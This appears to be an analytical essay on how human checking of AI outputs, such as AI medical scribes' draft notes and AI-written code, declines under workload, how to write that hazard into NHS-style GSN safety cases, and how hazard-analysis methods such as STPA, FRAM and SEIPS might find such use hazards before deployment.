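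Other hospitals have seen a smaller increase in patient visits. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, about a fifth of whom had adopted a scribe. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, or roughly two a month, which is less than half the other study's estimate. Neither study shows whether clinicians fitted in the extra appointments by spending less time reading drafts.

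The best evidence on what happens to checking when output rises comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code that a colleague would normally review before they are added. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

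Human review did not keep pace with the company's total number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

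These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes was growing too. If the 89% held during the same baseline months, changes with no human review went from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large, which is about nine times as many. Even so, people at the company probably did more reviewing overall than before.

He and colleagues did not find that code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (a "revert") fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had never caught much. The defects may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues point out that many defects and incidents never lead to a revert, so the revert data rule out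 a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their old level, but pull requests rose faster, so the share of pull requests that were reverted fell. This is good news for a company that cares about the quality of a typical change. But a safety case usually has to consider the total number of failures that reach people, which can grow even while the failure rate falls. For example, if the doctors at a medical practice see a fifth more patients, they can make more mistakes in total even if they make fewer per patient.

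The details also help to separate workflow pressure from automation bias. If reviewers had stopped looking because they trusted the AI, its pull requests should have received less attention than those written by people. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than trusted the AI too much. The company also chose to send some pull requests through automatic approval, so part of the change was a management decision. This makes it less like drift, which nobody decides on, and easier to foresee.

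The company is unusual in having unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to hit. Data from open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed some. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for it. The review rate was lowest, at times below 30%, for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. But even in early 2024, before such agents were in use, other people reviewed only about half of that group's work.

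### Supervising differently

Checking less often does not always mean supervising less. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Taken alone, this increase looks like complacency.

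But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. A beginner approves each step and so has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This reading is reasonable and fits how people supervise a competent colleague. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who change the default because they want the agent to be more independent once they know what it can do.

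Having users approve every step may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so careful users could also approve that many. Still, a safety case should not give an approval step much credit just because it exists.

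The reassuring interpretation also calls for caution. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more confident from the beginning. The study measured approvals and interruptions, so it cannot show whether experienced users stop the agent at the right moments. The two interruption rates also don't give a fair comparison of vigilance, because a beginner can stop an action by refusing permission rather than interrupting.

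The strategy also depends on users being able to see that something has gone wrong. When a program crashes or fails a test, the user knows to step in. But a clinical note that leaves out an allergy looks just like a note for a patient who has none, so a doctor who waits for a sign of trouble may not notice the error until the patient has a reaction.

Scribe users have found their own new ways to supervise the tool, mostly by changing what goes into it. Many of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed speak differently during consultations so the scribe captures what they need. They describe aloud where a patient is pointing, narrate an examination as they do it, or sum up the plan at the end. A doctor who does this could safely spend less time on the draft, but would look careless if judged by the number of words they edited. But Guo and colleagues warn that more medical jargon in the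 room could confuse patients, particularly those with limited English. The interviews came from one institution and mainly from heavy users, and they provide no figures on whether the habit prevents errors.

### Which directions and sizes an author could use

Someone writing the safety case for a scribe could assume the direction of a few effects with reasonable confidence. Doctors reason worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even after training. People will spend some of the time a tool saves on more work. If output grows faster than the number of people available to check it, each item will get less human attention. Anyone who claims that one of these effects will not occur in a particular clinic should have to provide evidence.

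Skill loss is less certain, because the evidence for it comes heavily from one before-and-after study and there is some evidence against it. It is plausible enough to include as a hazard, but it is not an established fact. The claim that doctors edit an AI scribe's notes less and less has even weaker support. An author who expects checking to decline is relying on older automation research and clinicians' reports, and should say so instead of citing the scribe data as proof.

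Hardly any of these effect sizes will transfer to another workplace. The drop in scores in the Pakistani trial depended on how many mistakes the researchers chose to insert, as well as on the doctors' weaknesses. The fall in code review depended on one company's target and its policy on automatic approval. Even the simplest measure, the number of extra patients a doctor sees, differs by more than a factor of two between the American studies.

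The most usable numbers are those an organisation collects about its own tool and staff, as Taylor and colleagues did. Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain a dangerous error, doctors leave 14.9% of drafts untouched, and the untouched drafts are as likely as the rest to contain such an error. Then about 0.8% of signed notes would contain a dangerous error that nobody had tried to fix. A practice that writes 100 notes a day would produce about four of these in a five-day week.

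This estimate could be too high, since doctors presumably leave a draft alone more often when it is right. It could also be too low, because a doctor may tidy the wording of a note and miss the wrong dose. The estimate shows that the hazard deserves attention, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also describes volunteers in the first two months of a pilot, while the safety case has to cover the rest of the staff from the sixth month on.

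## Writing a sociotechnical hazard into a safety case: an AI medical scribe

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, expects two safety cases for an AI scribe. The supplier writes one under the standard DCB0129, and the hospital or practice that deploys the scribe writes the other under DCB0160. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, lists what the two standards together require: a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log, a safety case, and a documented decision about how much residual risk the organisation will accept on its patients' behalf.

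The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before this kind of scribe existed. From June to September 2026, NHS England consulted on revising them, but it has not yet replaced them. NHS England concedes in its background paper, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, that the standards do not adequately address AI or "ambient voice technologies", the NHS term for scribes. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them, though NHS England will probably use newer legal powers to make future versions binding.

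For many scribes, these two documents are the main safety argument that anyone has to write. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that this leaves them outside the rules that would require safety testing before deployment. Twenty-seven scribes are in use in England.

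### What NHS England asks for

Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". An appendix lists "overreliance or automation bias from users" as a possible risk that the organisation will then need to mitigate, so the hazard is already documented for anyone writing a safety case for a scribe in England.

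The appendix has separate entries for errors in the scribe's output, over-reliance, and poor integration with clinical workflows. An author who follows it entry by entry might log "note contains an error" with the control "clinician reviews output", and "over-reliance" with the control "staff training". But over-reliance means that clinicians fail to review the output properly, so the first control is only as effective as the training. A log with one row per hazard does not make this dependency obvious.

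Safety case authors have had little official help with this. In May 2026, NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed example hazard logs and safety cases as forthcoming. The AI Airlock, a regulatory testing programme, found that existing human factors standards do not fully cover over-reliance or automation bias, according to slides from BCS, the British professional body for computing.

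### An argument about wrong notes

This example and its numbers are invented. A group of GP practices has 100 doctors who each see 100 patients a week, so its AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a week. Five per cent of the drafts contain a significant error, meaning one that could affect a patient's care. The group has decided to tolerate at most 100 such errors a week in its records, and the safety case must show that it stays within that limit. A real safety case would also have to justify the limit.

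In GSN, the relevant fragment has these nodes:

- The top goal is "No more than 100 significant drafting errors a week enter patients' records".
- A context node beside it identifies the practices and the version of the scribe, and defines "significant".
- The strategy is to argue separately about how many errors the scribe makes and how many the doctors remove.
- On the left, a goal reads "No more than 5% of drafts contain a significant error". Its solution is the supplier's test report.
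- On the right, the argument needs something about doctors checking notes.

The argument depends mostly on the right-hand branch. The scribe produces 500 faulty drafts a week, so doctors have to correct at least 400 of them (80%) for the top goal to be true. A hurried author will probably write "clinicians check every note" without giving a number. That sentence could go in at least four places in the safety case, and a reviewer should respond differently to each.

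The author can treat clinician review as **context** by defining the scribe's use as "use in which a clinician checks every note". GSN does not require evidence for a context node. A note that a doctor signs unread then falls outside the argument and doesn't count against it, just as the insulin pump argument did not cover the nurse who used a quicker way to set the pump. The reviewer should ask how much of the actual use fits this definition. If doctors check only 60% of notes, the argument does not cover the other 4,000 a week.

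Suppliers have a precedent for this choice. According to NHS England's letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the MHRA includes review by a clinician in its description of the scribes it will not regulate. Checking is therefore part of how the regulator defines the product.

If the safety case records doctors' checking of the scribe's notes as an **assumption**, drawn as an oval marked A, the reader can at least see that the conclusion depends on it. The reviewer should ask whether the assumption is true and whose job it is to find out. This can be an honest choice for a supplier, which has no way to watch doctors in every surgery. The deploying organisation then has to support the supplier's assumption as a claim in its own safety case.

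Suppliers do hand over work in this way. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, written for organisations that deploy its software for recording patients' consent, includes a section for the mitigations that the organisation must implement itself. It also includes a ready-made statement that every hazard is acceptable or tolerable and "no further mitigation is required at this time". The organisation would presumably want to establish that this is true before adopting the statement. With a scribe, the danger is that the practice cites the supplier's safety case as its evidence, while the supplier's safety case assumes that the practice's doctors check the notes. Neither document would then contain evidence that the doctors do so.

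**As a control with its own evidence.** The author can instead write a goal that could turn out to be false: "Doctors correct at least 80% of significant errors before signing". The reviewer should then ask for the evidence and check that it measures correction. Training records show that doctors were told to check the notes, and signature logs show that they clicked a button, but neither measures how many errors they corrected. NHS England's letter makes users "responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" what a scribe produces, but a safety case needs to establish whether they do so.

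There is plenty of evidence that review lets errors through. Stanciuc describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the first word of "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a drug's name with a similar one. These cases came from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, which found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. Fortune (2025) reported on a different kind of NHS tool, whose output a clinician was supposed to review. The practice apparently failed to deal with factual errors before they entered a patient's record. These cases show that review sometimes fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody collects the errors that doctors fix.

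Measuring how often doctors correct significant errors requires an audit that compares recordings of consultations with the drafts and the signed notes. The supplier must keep the recordings long enough for this, and NHS England suggests that organisations ask about retention. If the group audits 400 notes, about 20 of the drafts will contain a significant error. If the doctors corrected 16 of those, the estimated correction rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the auditors would need around 250 faulty drafts, and therefore about 5,000 notes. Improving the scribe would make it harder to show that doctors are checking its drafts, because halving the error rate would double the audit to 10,000 notes, a full week's output.

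The author can write the hazard as a claim with a defeater, which is a stated reason why the claim might be false. The author keeps the 80% goal and attaches this defeater to it: "Doctors will check less once most drafts are right and the clinic has filled the time saved". The reviewer should ask what answers the defeater. No audit from the first month can, because the defeater is about later months. A better answer would include time reserved for checking, repeated audits, and a correction rate below which the group would change something. If the author has no answer, the defeater stays open in the document, and whoever owns the risk has to knowingly accept the risk or refuse it.

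How the safety case treats doctors' checking matters when the checking fails. Suppose an audit in the sixth month finds that doctors correct only half of the significant errors. If checking was part of the context, every statement in the argument can still be true, but the argument no longer applies to many of the notes. If it was an assumption, the assumption is false, but someone has to remember that it was made. If it was a claim, the audit directly contradicts it. If the claim also had a defeater and a threshold attached, the group had already agreed what to do next.

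The supplier could sensibly state checking as an assumption, while the deploying organisation states it as a claim with a defeater. This creates more work for the deploying organisation, and small practices may have no one to do it.

### How a better scribe can fill the record with more errors

Suppose the supplier releases an update that halves the error rate to 2.5%, or 250 faulty drafts a week. If doctors still corrected 80% of them, only 50 errors would reach the record each week. But if doctors check drafts less carefully, partly because the scribe has improved, and correct only half of the faulty ones, 125 errors would reach the record each week. That is more than before the update and over the group's limit.

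| Invented case | Faulty drafts a week | Share corrected | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| After the update, same checking | 250 | 80% | 50 |
| After the update, break-even | 250 | 60% | 100 |
| After the update, relaxed checking | 250 | 50% | 125 |

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *N* be the number of notes, *e* the share of drafts with an error, and *m* the miss rate, which is the share of those errors that doctors fail to correct. The number of errors that reach the record is *N* × *e* × *m*. If *N* stays the same, the new total is larger than the old one when

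*e*₂ × *m*₂ > *e*₁ × *m*₁, which is the same as *m*₂ / *m*₁ > *e*₁ / *e*₂.

More errors reach the record when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here the error rate fell by a factor of 2, while the miss rate rose by a factor of 2.5, from 20% to 50%. The break-even miss rate is 40%, so doctors need to correct at least 60% of errors to keep the update from making the records worse.

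A supplier could fairly reply that a large enough improvement in the drafts outweighs any decline in checking, because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. In the example, a fivefold improvement would leave 100 faulty drafts a week, so the group would stay within its limit even if every doctor signed every note unread. The factor needed is one divided by the original miss rate. For unusually careful doctors who miss only 5% of errors, it is twenty, so the practices that check best need the largest improvement before they could stop checking without signing more faulty notes.

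Scribes may well improve that much, some quickly. But the supplier would have to show that improvement in the errors that matter, and the formula counts all significant errors equally. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from clinicians at a large American health system and found that the most significant safety risks came from errors about medication and treatment. If an update fixes misspelt clinic names but not swapped drugs, *e* falls but the danger hardly changes. The miss rate may also rise even if clinicians check as carefully as before, because the remaining errors are the hardest to spot.

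The lower error rate also means that doctors do more checking for each error they find. A doctor with 20 notes a day meets one faulty draft a day on average at launch, and one every two days after the update. If a careful check takes two minutes, that is now 80 minutes of checking per faulty draft, and most people would start to wonder whether they could spend that time better.

### Who gets the saved minutes

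Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the scribe saves each doctor 3 minutes of writing per note and that checking the note carefully takes 2 minutes. The net saving is 1 minute, but the group's managers have read about the 3 minutes and plan the clinics as if all 3 were free.

Before the scribe, each patient took 15 minutes including the note, so a doctor saw 20 patients in five hours. Managers now allow 12 minutes and book 25. Checking each note carefully would take two minutes, or 50 minutes for all 25, and the schedule leaves no time for this. The doctor can finish 50 minutes late every day, check less carefully, or do some of each. If managers had allowed 14 minutes per patient, to include the check, the doctor would have seen 21 patients. So four of the five extra appointments use up time that the safety case relies on for checking.

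The extra appointments also increase the number of notes the group produces, to 12,500 a week. At an error rate of 2.5% and a correction rate of 50%, about 156 errors reach the record each week. To stay within the limit of 100, doctors would have to correct 68% of errors instead of 60%, even though the new schedule leaves them less time to check each note.

Managers who book clinics this way would be doing roughly what the NHS has asked of them. In its letter, NHS England says that scribes can "help create capacity for additional appointments", and it also asks boards to consider automation bias. Its page on adopting scribes cites a study in which appointments became 8.2% shorter and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift, and says that the NHS has directed organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". Anyone who plans clinics from such figures ought to find out how carefully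 the doctors in the study checked their notes, because if they skimmed, part of the time saved came from checking less.

Patients on a waiting list can come to harm too, so four more appointments per doctor per day might do more good than the additional errors do harm. But a safety case for the scribe won't count that benefit unless its author argues for it openly, and whoever decides to give up checking for shorter waits should know they are making that trade-off. The group would also struggle to argue that doctors don't have time to check, because the scribe still saves a minute per note after a careful check.

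Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying there is some understanding of how many minutes scribes save but very little of "what those minutes enable". NHS England's guidance mentions that one provider, City Health Care Partnership, used the time saved as protected time for staff education and training. A practice could protect time for checking notes in the same way. The safety case would then have another goal, "The schedule reserves two minutes per note for checking", with the appointment book as evidence. The appointment book is much easier to inspect than a doctor's attention, but it wouldn't prove that anyone used the reserved time to read the notes.

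Training is the more popular remedy. In *Logging the hazard*, a sponsored article in Healthcare Today (2026), a GP who works for the scribe company Heidi argues that the safety control for scribes is a clinician reading carefully, and that almost nobody has been trained to do this. The GP discloses the commercial interest. The point about training is sound, since doctors may not know which kinds of error to look for, but a well-trained doctor still needs the two minutes to check.

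### What a tree of claims shows badly

An author can state everything in this example in GSN. "Doctors correct at least 68% of significant errors in every month of the first two years" is a valid goal, and so is "No manager adds appointments without a new audit". A goal only has to be a statement that could be false, so an author can write any hazard they can describe as a goal. The author runs into problems when they need to show how the statements affect one another.

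GSN's arrows connect a goal to its support, but they don't connect supporting goals to each other. When the supplier releases the update, somebody changes the left-hand goal from 5% to 2.5% and attaches a new test report. Nobody changes the right-hand branch, where the old audit still supports the 80%. A reviewer who traces the change upwards will conclude that the argument has become stronger, because it now implies that 50 errors a week reach the record. The true number is 125 because the update affected both branches, but the reviewer has no arrow to follow from one to the other.

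An author can partly repair this by adding a context node to the audit, recording the software version and appointment length at the time. Anyone who changes either would then have a reason to look at the audit again. This works only for the links the author has already thought of.

Feedback loops are harder to draw. Doctors who check less find fewer errors, which leads them to check even less. GSN bans loops in the reasoning of an argument, but an author can still describe this one inside a node. However, a reader who looks at the shape of the diagram will see two separate branches, each apparently sound.

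The diagram also has no time axis. A solution node refers to a document from a particular date, but the goal above it has no date unless the author adds one. NHS England limits pilots to four months, so even a well-run pilot needs a further argument to support a claim about how doctors work in the sixth month. In GSN, the line from the pilot report to the goal looks the same with or without that argument.

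Defenders of GSN can reasonably reply that the tree doesn't have to show the dynamics because its evidence can. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Aircraft have many feedback loops, which engineers analyse with equations and simulations, and they cite the results in a solution node. In the same way, the group could model how doctors' checking responds to error rates and workload, use it to simulate two years, and cite the results under the goal "No more than 100 errors a week enter the record at any time in the first two years".

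This reply is right that such a model is possible, and including one would improve a safety case. But the model needs a number for how much checking declines as the scribe improves. Suppose that each halving of the error rate multiplies the miss rate by 1.4. The update then raises the miss rate from 20% to 28%, and about 70 errors a week reach the record, comfortably within the limit. If each halving instead multiplies the miss rate by 2.8, the miss rate rises to 56% and about 140 errors a week reach the record. Both models include the feedback, and both would look equally credible in a solution node.

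Engineers can measure the equivalent number for an aircraft in a wind tunnel or a test flight, but the scribe studies have not yet supplied one for doctors. The best long-term data on how much doctors edit their drafts are too inconsistent to provide it. The author therefore has to put the model's key number back into the tree as a separate claim, where a reviewer can ask for evidence. At launch, the group's own doctors can't supply that evidence because they haven't yet had time to change how they work.

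## Finding these hazards before people are harmed

The authors of the scribe's safety case could write about doctors checking less because they had thought of it. A sceptic may doubt that they will think of everything. The completeness argument puts this doubt in three steps:

1. A safety case argues only about hazards that its authors have identified.
2. Nobody can identify some hazards of use until people are using the system.
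3. Therefore, a safety case that a regulator accepts before use leaves those hazards out.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim that a safety case covers only identified hazards is nearly true by definition, since nobody can write a goal about a hazard they haven't thought of. But a hazard missing from the safety case may still have a control. For example, if a practice sends patients a copy of every note, some patients will catch errors of a kind nobody predicted.

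The claim that some hazards can't be identified before use is less secure. It is false for hazards of a known type that can be measured, because data on them can already be collected.

The argument seems to cover hazards that are known in kind but of unknown size, such as skimming before the scribe's launch, only if "identify" changes meaning partway through. If identifying a hazard means describing it, the authors have identified skimming and the argument doesn't apply to it. If it means measuring the hazard, they haven't identified skimming, but then the claim that a safety case argues only about identified hazards is false, because authors can include hazards whose size they don't know.

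The claim is most plausible for hazards that no one has thought of yet. Even so, an author who spent an afternoon asking what else an employer might do with the scribe's transcripts could well have thought of using them in appraisals. Other hazards may depend on unpredictable events, such as the launch of a future product that reads the notes.

The completeness argument therefore shows that a safety case may omit hazards of use, but not that it must omit user adaptation. How much it omits depends partly on how thoroughly the people writing it search for these hazards.

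### A pump that nobody had used

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) describes the SAM project, which looked for hazards in the use of a still hypothetical autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. The imagined patient is 68 and has diabetes and sepsis. Staff scan barcodes for the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe. If these match, the pump programs itself and starts giving insulin without a final human confirmation. It measures the patient's blood sugar continuously and, within set limits, learns how much insulin the patient needs.

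The team mapped how staff give insulin now and looked for the errors people could make. They then mapped the same process with the new pump. An anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part in the analysis, and the team interviewed ten more clinicians.

They found four areas of difficulty. The pump has to hand over to a person when it can't manage a situation, which means deciding when to hand over, to whom, what information to give and how to convey it. Its design has to allow for the ways staff adapt their work to circumstances. Nurses have to supervise the pump as well as operate it, so they need to know its weaknesses. Finally, nurses may trust the pump too much. In the project's example of automation bias, the pump has managed septic patients well before, but does not detect that the current patient needs tighter control of blood sugar.

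People can identify some hazards of use before anyone has used the system. Finding a remedy is harder. In the project's example, a trained clinician reads the pump's explanation of its decision and spots the mistake. But Sujan and colleagues also cite a driving study whose participants were trained on the limits of an autonomous car, yet within a week relied on it and spent most of their time reading or on their phones. A short trial could reveal adaptation this fast, but it would miss changes that take six months.

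### STPA and the nurse's picture of the pump

Two older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from each component and ask how it might fail and what would happen next. Neither is an obvious way to find hazards that arise when nothing fails.

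Leveson, who also criticizes safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with accidents of this kind. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe its steps in a handbook. The SAM team used other methods, but their pump is convenient for illustrating STPA.

The analyst begins with **losses**, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the pump, one loss is that a patient dies or is injured.

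The analyst next identifies **hazards**, which STPA defines more narrowly than the Ministry of Defence does. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the patient's blood sugar is outside the safe range". A distracted nurse is a possible cause of this hazard, and the analyst considers causes later. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from causes because an analyst who names particular causes too early may overlook others.

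The analyst then draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the page and feedback goes up. Managers set staffing levels, doctors prescribe, nurses start the pump or override it, and the pump sets the flow of insulin. Blood sugar readings go up to the pump, and the pump's display and alarms give feedback to the nurse. A command arrow means only that someone can give a command, not that anyone will obey it. The commands and feedback form loops, which GSN does not allow.

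For each command, the analyst looks for four types of **unsafe control action**. The table applies them to a nurse taking over from the pump.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The nurse leaves the pump in charge when it can't control the patient's blood sugar |
| Taking the action | The nurse takes over from a pump that is working well and sets a worse rate |
| Wrong time or order | The nurse takes over after the patient's blood sugar has become dangerously low |
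| Wrong duration | The nurse hands control back before the patient is stable |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe action will fit one of the four types. This doesn't guarantee that the analyst has listed every unsafe action, just as "odd or even" covers every whole number without listing any of them.

**Causal scenarios** come last and explain why someone would take an unsafe action. People act on a mental model, their own picture of what the system is doing. This picture can be wrong because the display is wrong, the nurse misreads or ignores it, the information comes too late, or the pump doesn't show it at all. With the septic patient, the display might correctly show that the pump is meeting its target, but not that the target is wrong for this patient.

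The handbook also includes decision rules that become inadequate over time. A nurse might start with the rule "check the rate every hour" and, after a hundred uneventful infusions, end up with "check when the alarm sounds". An analyst can write down this kind of adaptation before the pump is built.

The search for faulty feedback can also lead to better remedies. The handbook describes a flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer than they would in a real aircraft. The best solution was to fix the software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals. Similarly, a doctor who misses an error in a scribe's draft usually never hears about it. An STPA of the scribe ought to reveal this gap, and the practice could then tell each doctor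 which errors its audits had found in their notes.

However, the analyst examines only the arrows on the diagram. If no arrow connects the scribe's transcripts to the managers, the table of four types will not lead the analyst to consider that managers might use the transcripts to appraise doctors.

### FRAM and the prescription that came late

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how people do a job when it goes well. The analyst divides the work into activities and describes each one by six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, how much time it has, and what guides or limits it. One activity may produce what another needs to start, so the activities form a network. The analyst then considers how each activity normally varies, for instance by happening late or in a rough form, and traces the effects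 through the network. The method is named after resonance in physics because small variations in the work can combine into a large one, as small vibrations can.

As an example of everyday variation, the SAM project found that nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has prescribed it and ask for the prescription afterwards. They consider how risky and urgent the drug is and whether the doctor is available. Giving the drug early violates the protocol but helps the unit run smoothly.

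Suppose the new pump requires an electronic prescription but has a manual override. A busy doctor agrees to the insulin aloud but doesn't enter the prescription until an hour later. In the meantime, the nurse uses the override so that the patient doesn't have to wait. After the shift changes, a new nurse sees a fresh prescription with no infusion recorded against it and starts a second one, giving the patient a double dose. The late paperwork, the override and the shift change are all ordinary, and the override was helpful, but together they caused the overdose.

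Banning the override would prevent this accident but would make urgent patients wait. It would probably be better to have the pump record every override where the next nurse will look. FRAM is well suited to finding such solutions because the analyst has to work out why people depart from the procedure. But the analyst needs to know how people actually do the work, and before launch can observe only the old way of working and has to guess how it will change.

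### SEIPS and the wider work system

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) produced a model that is more like a map of the workplace than a procedure for deriving hazards. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, list its six elements. For the infusion pump, they might lead an analyst to ask:

- **Persons:** How much experience do the nurses have of managing insulin without the pump?
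- **Tasks:** What else is a nurse doing when the pump asks for help?
- **Tools and technology:** Does the pump's record appear in the system that doctors read?
- **Organisation:** Will managers give each nurse more patients once the pumps arrive?
- **Physical environment:** Can the nurse hear the alarm from the next bed?
- **External environment:** Do regulators or suppliers put pressure on the hospital to use the pump in a particular way?

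Asking these questions before an STPA helps the analyst decide what belongs on the control diagram. With the scribe, asking what the organisation wants from its recordings could prompt someone to draw the missing arrow to the managers.

Preston and colleagues also reviewed 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous systems that a University of York safety programme had supported. They found that only one, ASSIST, had applied a method to understand the wider work system. ASSIST studied an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service, using SEIPS with observations and interviews.

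The count of one is rather strict, because the review mentions three other projects that used STPA, one of them along with FRAM. The SAM project is also among the 22, although it analysed the clinical system around the pump. Some projects, such as a legal study of crewless ships, had less need of such a method. All 22 were research projects, so the review provides little evidence of what commercial suppliers do.

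Even so, Preston and colleagues' review contains some worrying examples. A project on fruit-picking robots scored the severity of its hazards, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had considered the full system. Another project described its work as "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take back control of a car. The reviewers thought this was too narrow, since a project can focus on people without studying the setting in which they will use the tool.

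### Does STPA find more?

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, found many more, and cost much less. Leveson invented STPA, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at workshops run by MIT, Leveson's university.

Comparisons from outside MIT are less favourable to STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in Stuttgart analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in groups and used a different method for each system. On average, the groups identified 44.3% of their safety requirements with STPA, 32.6% with FMEA and 23.1% with fault trees.

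These shares add up to 100%, so a requirement that two methods both produced was apparently counted twice. The students wrote about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but the shares don't show whether STPA found everything that FMEA did. A separate measure suggests that it didn't, since STPA covered 70% of the types of requirement, compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. STPA was the slowest method, averaging 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The researchers weren't entirely disinterested either, because their group included a developer of STPA software.

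In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. They concluded that the two were similar, with neither clearly better.

Both studies concentrated on machinery and its software, but STPA is attractive for an AI scribe mainly because it includes people and organisations. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) is a more relevant test. It compared STPA with two other methods designed for whole work systems. STPA identified the most risks, but a long list may still be a poor one. All three methods had only weak to moderate reliability (whether an analyst gets the same results twice) and validity (whether the results match a reference analysis), with no significant difference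 between them.

One practical remedy is to use several analysts. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, one of the other methods in that comparison. Individual participants' results compared poorly with an expert analysis, but pooling them improved the results significantly. If this holds for STPA too, a hospital would do better to have a nurse, an engineer and a manager work separately and then merge their lists than to rely on one specialist.

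Two of that study's authors did the expert analysis, so even a perfect match would show only that the participants agreed with them. A better test would give analysts an old design and check whether they predict an accident they haven't heard about. Leveson and Thomas say that only STPA found the cause in some cases like this.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to frontier AI and found that it can identify causal factors, including human and organisational ones, that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. The paper also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months of part-time work using STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that would probably have led the company to prevent at least four major incidents if it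 had known about them earlier. This suggests that the method need not take much staff time. However, it is easier to see in hindsight which defects mattered, and Thomas co-wrote the account of the trial.

On balance, STPA is a sensible choice for finding hazards of use because it makes the analyst ask what people believe and what feedback they get. The evidence doesn't show that it finds all of them, or that it reliably beats other systematic methods.

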